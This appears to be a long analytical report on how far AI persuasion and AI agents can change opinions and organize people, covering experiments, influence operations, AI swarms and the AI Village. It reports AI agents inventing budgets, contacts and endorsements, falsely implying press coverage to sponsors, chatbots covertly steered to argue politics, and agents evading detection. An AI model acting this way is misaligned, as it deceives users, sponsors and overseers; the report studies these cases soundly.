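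The canvassers' firm had collected £824,297 from 22,583 donors in its real campaigns for the charity, or about £36.50 each. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier, and the canvassers might do better when asking for a larger sum in person. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, those who had talked with the AI or a canvasser no longer gave a detectably larger share of it than the control group did.

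The randomized trial *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) found that a chatbot raised people's intention to take a stool test by about 13 points. It raised their intention to have a colonoscopy, which serves the same purpose but is far more unpleasant, by about 4. A single AI-written message did about as well as the chatbot. The trial measured intentions, and the gap between the two tests might have been wider if it had counted completed tests.

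Voting takes more effort than signing a petition, and the evidence on whether AI can increase it is thin. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, studied Resistbot, a political chatbot that predates today's language models. Reminding its users to vote and telling them where and when raised their turnout in a 2019 election by 1.8 percentage points. People who already use a political chatbot are likely to be interested in politics, so this is another case of mobilizing people who were already sympathetic.

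More capable chatbots have not clearly done better, although their designers were trying to inform people rather than increase turnout. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave some Californians a chatbot that answered questions about measures on the November 2024 ballot, and gave others the official voter guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions correctly, but a week later, without access to either source, the two groups scored the same on a quiz. The chatbot had no clear effect on whether people said they had voted, or on how they said they had voted. Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that an AI voter guide increased people's intention to vote in a test with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. The two results are compatible because many people who intend to vote do not end up voting.

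No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI can persuade people to attend a meeting, join an organization, volunteer for several months or give money regularly. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) place small donations at the undemanding end of a range that extends to long-term volunteering and substantial personal sacrifice. Nearly all the evidence on AI persuasion concerns similarly undemanding acts. Researchers could fairly easily extend it to meetings and monthly donations, but they could not ethically persuade participants to join a strike that might get them fired or a march that police might attack. Experiments are therefore unlikely ever to cover such risky acts, on which many movements have depended.

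Small acts may lead to larger ones. A person who signs a petition hands over an email address, which an AI agent could use to ask them to write a letter and then to come to a meeting. Asking for gradually larger commitments worked well within one seven-minute conversation. If it also works over months, AI could produce committed activists. The effect on donations vanished, which is a reason for doubt, but nobody in that study stayed in touch with the donors.

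### Opponents and warnings

Hackenburg and colleagues describe politics as a contest between persuaders, but each participant in their experiments heard only one side of an issue, from one persuader. In a real campaign, opponents usually try to win the same people back.

If the effects of opposing conversations added up, a campaign whose AI moves people 12.9 points one way, against elite debaters who move them 8.3 points back, would come out 4.6 points ahead. If both campaigns used equally good AI, neither would gain anything, however persuasive the models were, and the advantage would go to whichever side talked to more people or talked to them last. Real effects probably don't add up so neatly, since the first conversation might make people harder to move, or the second might be fresher in their minds.

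Opponents can also counter AI persuasion without arguing the issue, by warning people about it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which some participants read a short warning before talking with an AI model instructed to change their attitude or belief. The warning reduced the AI's effect by about 46%. Labeling a message as AI-generated is apparently not enough, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels made no difference. A newspaper, a school or a rival campaign could issue warnings cheaply, but would have to reach people before the AI did.

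Caffier and colleagues tested persuasion in more direct competition. They showed participants six social media posts on one page, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. Posts written by an AI model raised slightly more than those written by students and graduates trained in behavioral science, and then slightly more than those written by ordinary Americans paid to write the most successful posts. Posts were limited to 280 characters, so the AI could not provide the large amount of information that seems to explain its success in conversation.

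### Candidates in real elections

An experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 tested preferences between candidates, which bear more directly on who governs than opinions on policies or donations to charity do. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot that favored Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements.

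People can shift on a preference scale without changing their vote. On a scale from 0 for Trump to 100 for Harris, someone who moves from 10 to 14 still votes for Trump. If likely Trump voters were spread evenly between 0 and 50, a shift of 3.9 points would move 7.8% of them past the midpoint. If most of them were close to 0, as committed supporters tend to be, far fewer would cross it.

Even measuring votes perfectly would not show the effect on power, because a few thousand participants scattered across a country cannot change who wins. To detect an effect on who wins, researchers would have to assign whole districts to receive AI persuasion or not, and persuade enough voters to change some of the results. This would be hard to justify in a real election. The winner would still need officials, courts and legislators to cooperate, which no experiment on voters can measure.

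### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Researchers arranged all of these conversations, and far fewer people join in outside a study. A seller of AI campaign texts estimates in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5% to 10% of recipients reply. A company that already runs a popular chatbot could avoid this problem by secretly instructing the chatbot to add political arguments to conversations that users start for their own reasons.

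Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot to test this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot. For the next eight weeks, it argued against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

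The researchers chose basic income to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people, because few Americans have firm opinions about it and it is relevant to everyday questions about jobs and money. They also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, though the payment did not depend on discussing basic income.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. The researchers estimate that if the proposal had been on a ballot, covert persuasion would have changed the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point estimate could be due to chance, but the effect on the broader measure of opinion probably was not. Both methods were tested in the same experiment, so differences in the issue or the kind of people recruited cannot explain the gap.

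Lack of exposure explains part of it. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the biased chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested questions to everyone's home page, but 40% still never saw a mention. Overall, the covert instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of those people had changed as much as people did after the open conversation, the average effect would have been

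0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18 standard deviations

The actual effect was less than a fifth of that, so the covert arguments must also have been much weaker when people encountered them. They were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more opportunities to argue covertly received over twice as many covert arguments as people whose habits gave it few, but were no more persuaded.

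Some of the covert arguments' effect may also have worn off before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among participants who had raised a suitable subject within the previous 24 hours, the estimated effect of covert arguments was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. These participants may have differed from the rest in other ways, since they chose what to talk about and when.

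Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the chatbot restrained. A company could make it argue harder, bring up politics more often, or train the model itself to be more persuasive instead of just changing its instructions, but this would make the bias easier to notice. Users found even the restrained version slightly more biased than the ordinary one, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it after the study. They did not use it measurably less during the eight weeks, but they were being paid to stay. Users of a commercial chatbot could leave if they noticed the bias and had a comparable alternative.

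## Field evidence: who AI persuasion reaches and who owns the channels

Velez and colleagues had to pay people to keep using their chatbot. A political campaign can't do that, so it has to get people's attention before it can persuade them. American campaigns and covert propagandists have both been trying to do this with AI. There are some figures for how many people responded, but almost no evidence on whether anyone changed their mind.

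### Texting a million voters

The best-documented campaign took place before Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election. Defend Our Courts, a group supporting the liberal judge Chris Taylor, hired the company Convos to text voters identified as undecided and invite them to ask an AI assistant about the race. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), the group texted more than 1.1 million people, and over 10,000 (about 0.9%) responded. Deseret News (2026) reports that these conversations took place in less than three weeks. Taylor won easily, but neither account includes an estimate of how many votes the assistant changed.

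Another firm, Vector Political, had a similar response rate. One of its partners told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. The partner estimates that only 10% to 20% of the people who reply exchange ten or more texts, so most replies don't lead to conversations like the 14-minute ones in the experiments.

Even so, Convos went from working with 10 campaigns in 2025 to roughly 50 by July 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in heavily Republican West Virginia. Parsi is "personally pretty against AI" but adopted the chatbots to make voters feel heard. Software that answers every reply within 30 seconds could replace a good deal of labor for a candidate with few volunteers, although it can't get voters to reply in the first place.

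Wider use may even make replies rarer. Jessica Alter, whose organization helps Democrats with digital campaigning, told NPR that political texts worked until campaigns sent too many, and she doubts that AI can fix a channel people already hate. If AI makes each conversation cheaper, every campaign has a reason to send more texts, which makes voters more likely to ignore all of them. Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* suggests that ordinary texts already have only modest effects.

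### How many votes a text campaign could change

A rough calculation can combine these response rates with the effects measured in experiments:

votes changed = people targeted × share who converse × share persuaded per conversation × share of the effect left on polling day

Suppose a campaign texts one million people, all of whom will vote. The calculation sets the effect of a conversation at either the 3.9-point shift between American presidential candidates that AEI describes or the 12.9-point shift on policy issues that Hackenburg and colleagues found among the people they later surveyed again. It treats each point as one person in a hundred changing their vote, which is crude and probably too generous where voters are strongly committed. It also assumes that about 40% of the effect remains after a month, as in the earlier experiments on policy issues.

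| Share who converse | Votes changed: 3.9-point effect, a month before polling day | Votes changed: 12.9-point effect, a month before | Votes changed: 12.9-point effect, on polling day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 16 | 52 | 129 |
| 1% | 156 | 516 | 1,290 |
| 10% | 1,560 | 5,160 | 12,900 |

At a response rate of 1%, about what the two firms achieved, the campaign changes between 156 and 1,290 votes. If all of these votes switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 0.03 to 0.26 percentage points. Few races are close enough for a shift of that size to decide them.

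The share of people who converse matters most because it varies most. It differs by a factor of 100 between the top and bottom rows, while the two effect sizes differ by a factor of about three. Persistence can vary by a factor of seven, from the full effect on polling day to about 15% of it after five to ten months, but a campaign can largely avoid this decay by waiting until the final week. Starting from 156 votes, making the model twice as persuasive adds another 156, while raising the response rate from 1% to 10% adds 1,404. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say that in digital persuasion generally, exposure varies far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure.

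People who answer a campaign's text also differ from people who join a paid study. Some already support the candidate, and others reply only to insult the sender. But someone who asks a real question about a judge they had never heard of may be unusually easy to persuade.

Persuading voters also costs money. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) used simulations to estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. At those prices, a campaign would still need $480,000 to $740,000 to persuade 10,000 voters, instead of $1 million. The paper concluded that chatbots were not yet a substantial threat to democracies because it is hard to expose enough people to them, but that the risk would probably grow as more people used chatbots.

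Effects this small are hard to detect in the field. Suppose Defend Our Courts had texted a random half of its 1.1 million voters, and researchers could see how everyone voted. If 1% of those texted conversed with the assistant and the effect on them was 3.9 points, the two halves would differ by about 0.04 percentage points, but chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 0.1 points. A better design would randomize only the people who reply, sending half of them to the persuasive assistant and half to a neutral one. With 10,000 replies, a 3.9-point effect would be about four times the typical chance difference. Researchers would still have to ask people how they voted, but a campaign could run this test now.

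### Covert influence operations

In a covert influence operation, organizers try to sway opinion while hiding who they are. Companies that supply AI models have an unusual view of these operations because they can read what the operators typed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases, including influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. Three OpenAI reports from 2026 give audience figures: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026), and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026).

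They rate operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for content that stays on one platform without spreading, to 6.

| Operation | Audience that OpenAI found | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Pages with a few hundred followers; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |
| Articles on African politics, probably from Russia | One page with about 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
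| Posts for the Russian network Rybar | 1.4 million subscribers to its main channel; one post with over 150,000 views | High 3 |
| Two Chinese campaigns about data centers, tariffs and OpenAI | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
| Promotion of a sham think tank, from Russia | Few views for most posts; related channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each | Low 3 |

The scale measures how far content spread. None of the three reports measures whether it changed anyone's opinion.

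The largest effort in these reports had plenty of organization. According to OpenAI, a user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports describing hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister, but the operators apparently went ahead without it. Their YouTube videos each had fewer than ten views, and their most popular image on the art site Pixiv had 108.

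The same operators may have had more success at silencing people than at persuading them. They claimed that they got the social network X to restrict a dissident's account by filing thousands of complaints against it. OpenAI confirmed the restriction but not its cause. This tactic requires staff, accounts and a platform that acts on complaints, but it doesn't require an audience.

Scammers in the same report also seem to have done better than the propagandists. A network probably based in Cambodia bought social media ads aimed at Indonesian men, then used a chatbot and human workers to draw them into a fake dating service. OpenAI thinks the network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though most of the evidence comes from the scammers' own messages. The scammers had paid advertising to reach victims and staff to collect the money. They also needed only a few people to respond,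 far fewer than a campaign to change national policy needs.

AI can help a weak operator much more when the operator doesn't need an audience, as in hacking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes lone individuals and small criminal groups running attacks that a year earlier would have required many skilled people. Propaganda, by contrast, has to interest readers, and OpenAI's reports contain no case in which AI gave an obscure propagandist a mass audience.

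### Why so few people engaged

Some of the operators were evidently not trying hard to reach real readers. Instructions for the Argentine operation required each fake account to post 20 times a day and asked for daily progress updates. OpenAI judged that the operation seemed designed to look engaging rather than to engage people. One participant worked for hire, and a contractor who is judged by the number of posts has little reason to care whether anyone reads them. An AI agent instructed to find real readers might do much better with the same accounts.

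Detection also kept audiences small. The operators of the campaign against Takaichi said they lost almost 200 social media accounts in the first few days. But OpenAI's reports can describe only the operations it caught, which may have been the clumsiest. OpenAI can't see what people do with models they download and run on their own computers. It also has an interest in how these findings look, particularly in June, when the operations it exposed were attacking its own industry.

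One accidental comparison suggests there is also a real limit. A user connected to Rybar generated seven posts from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each published by a different account. The most-viewed post had over 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Views differed by a factor of about 2,600 and followers by a factor of about 725, so most of the gap in views could have come from the gap in followers. The six posts were not identical, and the accounts surely differed in other ways, but better wording probably would not have closed a gap that large.

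The two operations with the highest ratings got around this limit by reaching the audiences of news sites that published their articles. Rybar's plans suggest that it did not expect posts to be enough either. A proposal for interfering in an African election included local agents and large public events, and its most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that anyone carried out these plans on the ground.

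All of this is weak evidence about what AI conversation could do, because most of these operators used AI to produce short comments, articles and images, while the large effects in experiments came from long one-on-one conversations. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, covert operations have reportedly begun to hold two-way conversations too. If they do so at scale, the low view counts from 2026 may be a poor guide to their effects, although the operations will still need people willing to reply.

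### The warning about AI swarms

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn of a more capable kind of operation, in which swarms of AI agents work together and imitate how people behave in groups. Each agent could maintain a personality for months, respond to what others say and coordinate with hundreds of other agents, whereas an ordinary fake account repeats a message until a platform removes it.

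Such agents lack followers but might earn them. One that spent a year giving good advice in a gardening forum would have acquaintances there before it mentioned politics. Nazi Party members had a similar advantage in their gymnastics clubs, though the other club members had also met them in person.

Some of the components needed to replace fake accounts automatically already exist. The Chinese contractors in OpenAI's June report wanted to build lasting, believable personas. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security software had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. If agents could replace fake accounts in the same way, platforms would find it much harder to keep operations small by removing accounts.

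None of the seven operations in OpenAI's 2026 reports worked like a swarm. People wrote the prompts, and the Chinese police effort employed hundreds of people. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, calls swarms a "plausible near-future escalation" and describes their full capabilities as still emerging. It also recommends that researchers define observable signs of a swarm, such as persistence and division of tasks. Until they do, the lack of documented cases is only modest evidence that swarms are rare, because a successful one would look like a group of people.

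A swarm would also need access to the places where people talk. Fake accounts that follow one another add no human readers, although they might cause a recommendation system to show their posts to real people. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to tighten identity checks as AI improves. If platforms required proof of identity, an operator would need real people willing to lend theirs, and a government or a large company can recruit such people more easily than a small group.

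### Companies that already have the audience

The makers of popular AI assistants don't have this problem. More than a billion people use AI, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics. These people start the conversations themselves and keep coming back, so a company could repeat an argument before its effect wore off. They also presumably trust the assistant enough to ask it for advice.

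Some voters ask chatbots directly how to vote. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter, Mia Taylor, who photographed her ballot and asked Anthropic's Claude whom to vote for. Claude initially declined because Anthropic, like other chatbot makers, designed it to avoid expressing political opinions. A company could change that design, and it would not need to buy phone numbers to reach voters who already use its chatbot.

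Even weak persuasion could matter with that much reach. Suppose 40% of a country's voters use one assistant, and its owner secretly instructs it to favor one side of a ballot measure. If this moves users by the 1 percentage point that Velez and colleagues estimated, the total vote moves by

0.40 × 1 = 0.4 percentage points

A rival that texted every voter in the country, with 1% conversing and a 3.9-point effect that had not faded, would move the total by

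0.01 × 3.9 ≈ 0.04 percentage points

The owner's effect is ten times as large, even though its assistant persuades each user far less. But the 1-point estimate could be due to chance, and it concerns an issue on which few Americans have firm views. An owner trying to influence a presidential election could well have a smaller effect.

Little is known about how assistants affect political views in ordinary use, and no study appears to have measured whether everyday use of a commercial assistant has changed how people vote. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which chatbots shifted people's political attitudes without being instructed to persuade them. But the neutral voter guide that Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested in California had no clear effect on how people said they voted. A great deal depends on how an assistant's owner sets it up, because assistants do not inevitably push their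 users in one direction.

Outsiders are already trying to influence what assistants tell people. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports on a study that recommended campaigns state their candidates' positions on particular issues more clearly online, because chatbots draw on campaign websites and party platforms. Chatbots also frequently cited YouTube clips of old interviews. Campaigns can influence these sources, but the assistant's owner decides how much weight to give them.

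The owner of a model can also refuse to serve one side. OpenAI did this to the operators it banned, and few people would object to that, but a company could do the same to a legitimate campaign. Still, the campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, and OpenAI found that the wider Chinese effort ran models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. As long as good models are free to download, no single company can deny anyone a persuasive AI. But a downloaded model comes without users, so controlling a popular assistant may give a company more lasting power than controlling the model behind it.

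### What could restrain an owner

Rival products restrain an owner only if users notice a bias and are willing to leave. Users in Velez and colleagues' study noticed the bias slightly, but people whose assistants hold years of their notes and messages may tolerate more bias than those users would.

Outsiders can look for bias by asking an AI assistant many questions and comparing the answers. The States United Democracy Center (2026) used a similar method to check accuracy. It reviewed nearly 1,000 AI answers about elections and found that fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website. An audit like this would probably detect a slant that every user sees. But if an assistant slanted only one conversation in 500, auditors who asked a thousand questions would find about two slanted answers, which would look like ordinary errors. They might not find a slant that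 appeared only to certain users at all.

Employees are harder to deceive because someone has to write the instruction or train the model, and others can usually see the change. Any of them could refuse or tell a journalist. This protection is weaker in a company where a few loyal people, or AI agents, can make the change alone.

The disclosure laws that NPR describes were written for campaigns that use AI, not for owners of commercial assistants. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, and New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose some uses of generative AI. Users of a commercial assistant already know they are talking to an AI system, but they would also need to know if its owner had told it to take a side. If the owner did this only in the last week before an election, users might not find out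 until after they had voted.

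## AI agents as organizers and employers: the record so far

Most challengers lack the audience and staff that the owner of a popular assistant already has, so they might use AI agents to do the organizing. In the invented campaign, a shortage of organizers left most of the volunteers idle. Agents that planned events, answered mail, recruited people, raised money and hired help might ease such a shortage. Several groups have let agents try these tasks, usually on a very small scale. The agents have become good at producing plans and documents, but they still depend on people for money, premises and most of their audience.

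### Twenty-three people in a park

AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, has run a trial called the AI Village since April 2025. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each agent has its own computer with internet access and talks to the other agents in a group chat. Staff give the agents a goal, usually a new one each week, and then rarely intervene. An agent can work with only a limited amount of information at once, so after every 40 actions it writes notes to keep and starts again from them.

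In May 2025, four agents set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* reports that 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on June 18.

The agents had a story within hours but went weeks without a venue. In 26 days they sent venues eight emails. One venue would have cost $7,500, but the agents had no money because OpenAI's o3 had invented their budget. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* lists other venues that required permits, charitable status or more notice than the agents could give. A library in Oakland had a suitable free room but closed at 5:30 pm on Saturdays, and the agents had planned a 7 pm start. About a week before the event, staff told them to stop looking and pick a public park.

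The agents could not make phone calls either, despite o3's claims that it could. Many websites would not let them open accounts without a phone number, identification or a solved CAPTCHA. An invitation service blocked o3 by requiring a code sent by text message.

The agents lost the most time to a mailing list that did not exist. o3 told another agent to look up a list of 93 contacts, and that agent created an empty file with the right name. The agents then recorded this list in their notes and spent four days searching for it, while people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Their sign-up forms also failed because they kept typing the links from memory and getting them wrong. Two days before the event, they thought nobody had signed up, until one of them checked the form and found eight responses.

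People supplied much of what the agents lacked. Viewers, who could write in the group chat at the time, reminded the agents that they had no budget and taught them to paste links. AI Digest found someone to stream the event. Larissa Schiavo, who had answered an agent's post on Twitter, hosted the event, read the story aloud and ran the votes on how it should continue. The agents produced the story, slides, website and sign-up form, and publicized the event.

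A lack of money, permission and ability held the agents back. A human volunteer without a budget would also have had to turn down the $7,500 venue, but would probably have settled on a park in the first week. The turnout is hard to interpret because AI Digest billed the gathering as the first organized by AI, and some people presumably came for that reason. A tenants' union that used agents to call a meeting would not draw people this way.

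### What newer agents did better

In February 2026, a larger group of agents tried to get a park cleaned. AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!* reports that 13 people signed up within five days, 10 of them for Devoe Park in New York. The agents had published an address that would have sent volunteers to a park three miles away, but this time one agent found the mistake and the others corrected it. They still struggled for hours with a sign-up form. AI Digest counted sign-ups, not attendance, so it is unclear how many people cleaned the park.

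One volunteer said an agent's article on why parks stay dirty had caught their attention, so the agents could persuade strangers to some extent. But nobody answered the agents' formal requests for human helpers. A woman named Alice did much of the recruiting. She found the project online, publicized it on Tumblr and brought a group of four. In Han's terms, the agents did the mobilizing, using forms and reminders, while Alice had relationships to draw on.

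In the spring of 2026, the Village's agents raised $510 from 17 donors for Doctors Without Borders, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, compared with $1,984 for other charities in their first fundraiser in 2025. The Village costs about $10,000 a month to run, although its agents were also working on other things.

The newer agents worked under tighter restrictions, so their lower total does not show that they are worse fundraisers. AI Digest had closed the group chat to viewers after August 2025, which removed a source of help and perhaps of donors. In April 2026 it began requiring agents to get approval before contacting strangers, and approvals were slow. Binksmith says AI Digest introduced the rule because agents often overestimated how much people would value hearing from them.

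Some of the limits came from the agents' own mistakes. GPT-5.4 assumed it could not open a YouTube channel, until a supporter corrected it. Kozobarich, an outside observer of the Village, says in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that the agents put more effort into proving their donation links were genuine than into reaching donors.

In June 2026 the Village organized another event in San Francisco, which allows a rough comparison with the first.

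| | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 33 days | 5 days |
| Venue | Public park | Rented hall |
| Main human help | Volunteer host, viewers' advice | An experienced event organizer, assigned from the start |
| Sign-ups | 8 known two days before | More than 70 |
| Attendance | 23 | 15 |

The details of the second event come mostly from AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, a summary that an AI model wrote and that may contain errors. It describes much more competent planning than for the first event. On the first day the agents agreed on a hall, a date and a sign-up page. One agent caught a wrong street number before it reached the flyers. Another, Claude Fable 5, tested the materials by imagining a shy guest who would not ask for help, and found several problems, which the agents fixed. This time the agents did not invent a budget or a mailing list.

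The agents could now plan an event well, but Schiavo still had to sign the rental agreement, do the shopping and get the printing done. During the event the agents could barely perceive the room. When a guest held a coat hanger up to the camera, three agents each misidentified it as something different. One agent took 69 seconds to respond to its cue because it was rewriting its notes, and another twice fell silent when its turn came.

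Claude Fable 5 missed the event because Anthropic had suspended access to the model hours earlier, after an export control directive from the US government. A movement that relies on one company's agents could lose all of them on the same day, for reasons unrelated to the movement. Agents built on downloaded models would not have this weakness.

Only about one in five of those who signed up came. Many of them had signed up after AI Digest's own newsletter announced the event, so the agents were relying on an audience that people had built. Two events of different kinds can't show whether AI is getting better at drawing a crowd, and the novelty may have worn off. But the second event drew fewer people despite better planning, a proper hall and a professional organizer, so planning was evidently not what limited attendance by then.

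### False claims

An agent in Manchester drew more people than either Village event. According to the blog post *ai agents lied to sponsors and thats the point*, which retells a report in The Guardian, three developers gave an agent called Gaskell an email address, LinkedIn access and the goal of organizing a meetup. About 50 people came. Gaskell had contacted roughly two dozen potential sponsors, falsely implied that The Guardian would cover the event, and tried to arrange £1,426.20 of catering that it could not pay for.

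The Village's agents made a similar false claim while trying to reduce global poverty in 2025. They built a tool for checking whether people qualified for benefits and offered it to charities. Kozobarich reports that Heifer International sent a polite rejection, probably an automatic one. The agents recorded it in their notes as an endorsement. By the end, they were telling other organizations that Heifer was using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people.

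False endorsements may get an unknown organizer a first hearing, but each one gives sponsors and members a reason to leave when they find out. That makes them a poor basis for an organization that needs the same people to cooperate next year. An agent seems able to make such claims without intending to deceive. In the Heifer case, the claim grew as agents copied and revised one another's notes.

### Earning money and hiring people

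Agents could earn the money they lack. In a 2025 Village contest to run online merchandise stores, the most successful agent made a profit of $126 in about three weeks, according to AI Digest. That result is old, and today's models would probably do better, but the profit would have to grow enormously to pay for a campaign.

An agent with money can buy some of the help that volunteers gave the Village for free. RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, invites AI agents to hire people for tasks online or in the physical world. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report that 99 of the 303 listings publicly visible on February 20 (32.7%) had come through channels meant for software. People using simple programs may have posted some of these, and the 99 listings came from only 28 account identifiers. The count would also miss any agent that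 used the ordinary website, because it would have looked like a person.

Workers were easy to find. The site reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, and the 303 listings attracted 50,953 applications. The median pay was $25 per worker. Yet requesters had marked only 37 listings as completed, and 35 of those showed no places filled. The listings offered 12,049 places in total, of which workers seem to have filled about 295, or 2.4%. (The paper at one point treats 295 as a number of listings, but that conflicts with its own count of open and cancelled listings.) One of the researchers applied for a small job, did it and sent proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid.

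The market was only weeks old, so many of the open listings could have been filled later. Simple screening rules flagged 52 of them as likely abuse, such as fraud, which is not work an organizer would want to rely on.

A later study, YeckehZaare's *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026), found 981 listings on May 31, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Requesters had already cancelled 531. The two studies searched differently, so the difference between 303 and 981 does not reliably measure growth. Of the 779 listings that advertised an actual task, the sites' own labels linked only 72 to an agent or bot, and those 72 were posted under 20 displayed names. Two rival marketplaces were nearly empty, and when YeckehZaare checked again in August, they had four open listings between them.

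YeckehZaare studied what workers had to provide as proof that they had done the job. About 37% of the 779 listings asked for photographs and 31% for proof of identity, and 56% scored 4 or 5 on a 0-to-5 scale of how much they demanded. An employer who cannot visit the site has to supervise through evidence like this, which takes up workers' time and reduces their privacy. The study covers only what listings requested, so it doesn't show whether the proof was adequate or whether anyone did the work.

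Among listings with an agent or bot label, 75% called for physical action, compared with 45% of those with a human label, as one would expect if agents hire people mainly to do what software can't. But YeckehZaare chose to compare the groups in detail after seeing the data, and 30 of the 72 agent-labeled listings were in one category, research fieldwork.

Paying people is a direct answer to Olson's free-rider problem. In the fare-cut example, RentAHuman's median pay of $25 would more than cover a commuter's cost of taking part. Paying all 10,000 commuters would cost $250,000, however, and they would have no reason to return once the money ran out. The Montgomery carpool used about 300 cars for roughly a year. If each driver had cost only $25 a day, the bill would have been

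300 × $25 × 365 ≈ $2.7 million

People who wanted the boycott to succeed did much of this work. A marketplace that makes hiring easy is therefore most useful to those who already have money and does little for a movement that relies mainly on its supporters' commitment.

### Adding agents to an existing group

An established civic group already has a bank account, a telephone and members who trust it, so agents could help it without first overcoming the obstacles that stopped the Village. The evidence that agents do help such groups is mostly testimony. Parsi, for example, describes using chatbots in West Virginia but does not say whether any more people volunteered. Mann's study of Resistbot measured a gain in turnout rather than in organizing.

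A national association with many local chapters could easily run a better test. It could give a random half of them an agent to follow up with new members and schedule meetings, then count active members and new leaders a year later. Counting only messages sent or hours saved would miss whether members are learning to lead, which matters most to Han.

### When agents have to work together

Replacing a large staff would take many agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will be made up only of agents where agents are faster or cheaper than people. But teams of agents also have coordination failures, some of which are familiar from human organizations.

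Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams made up of a project manager and eight programmers. In one task they had to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Since 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, for an average cost of at least

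(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to sacrifice one goal or the other, and the teams' software missed more sepsis cases than the single agent's. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 5 points or less with two older or less capable models. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of all, so better models don't always make worse teams.

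Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility. Programmers in a team were less likely to test the whole system, and when they saw that it would harm patients, they often left the problem alone because it was outside their assignment. Neither a group chat nor having agents review one another's work reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements and to make one agent responsible for them, with authority to change anyone's code.

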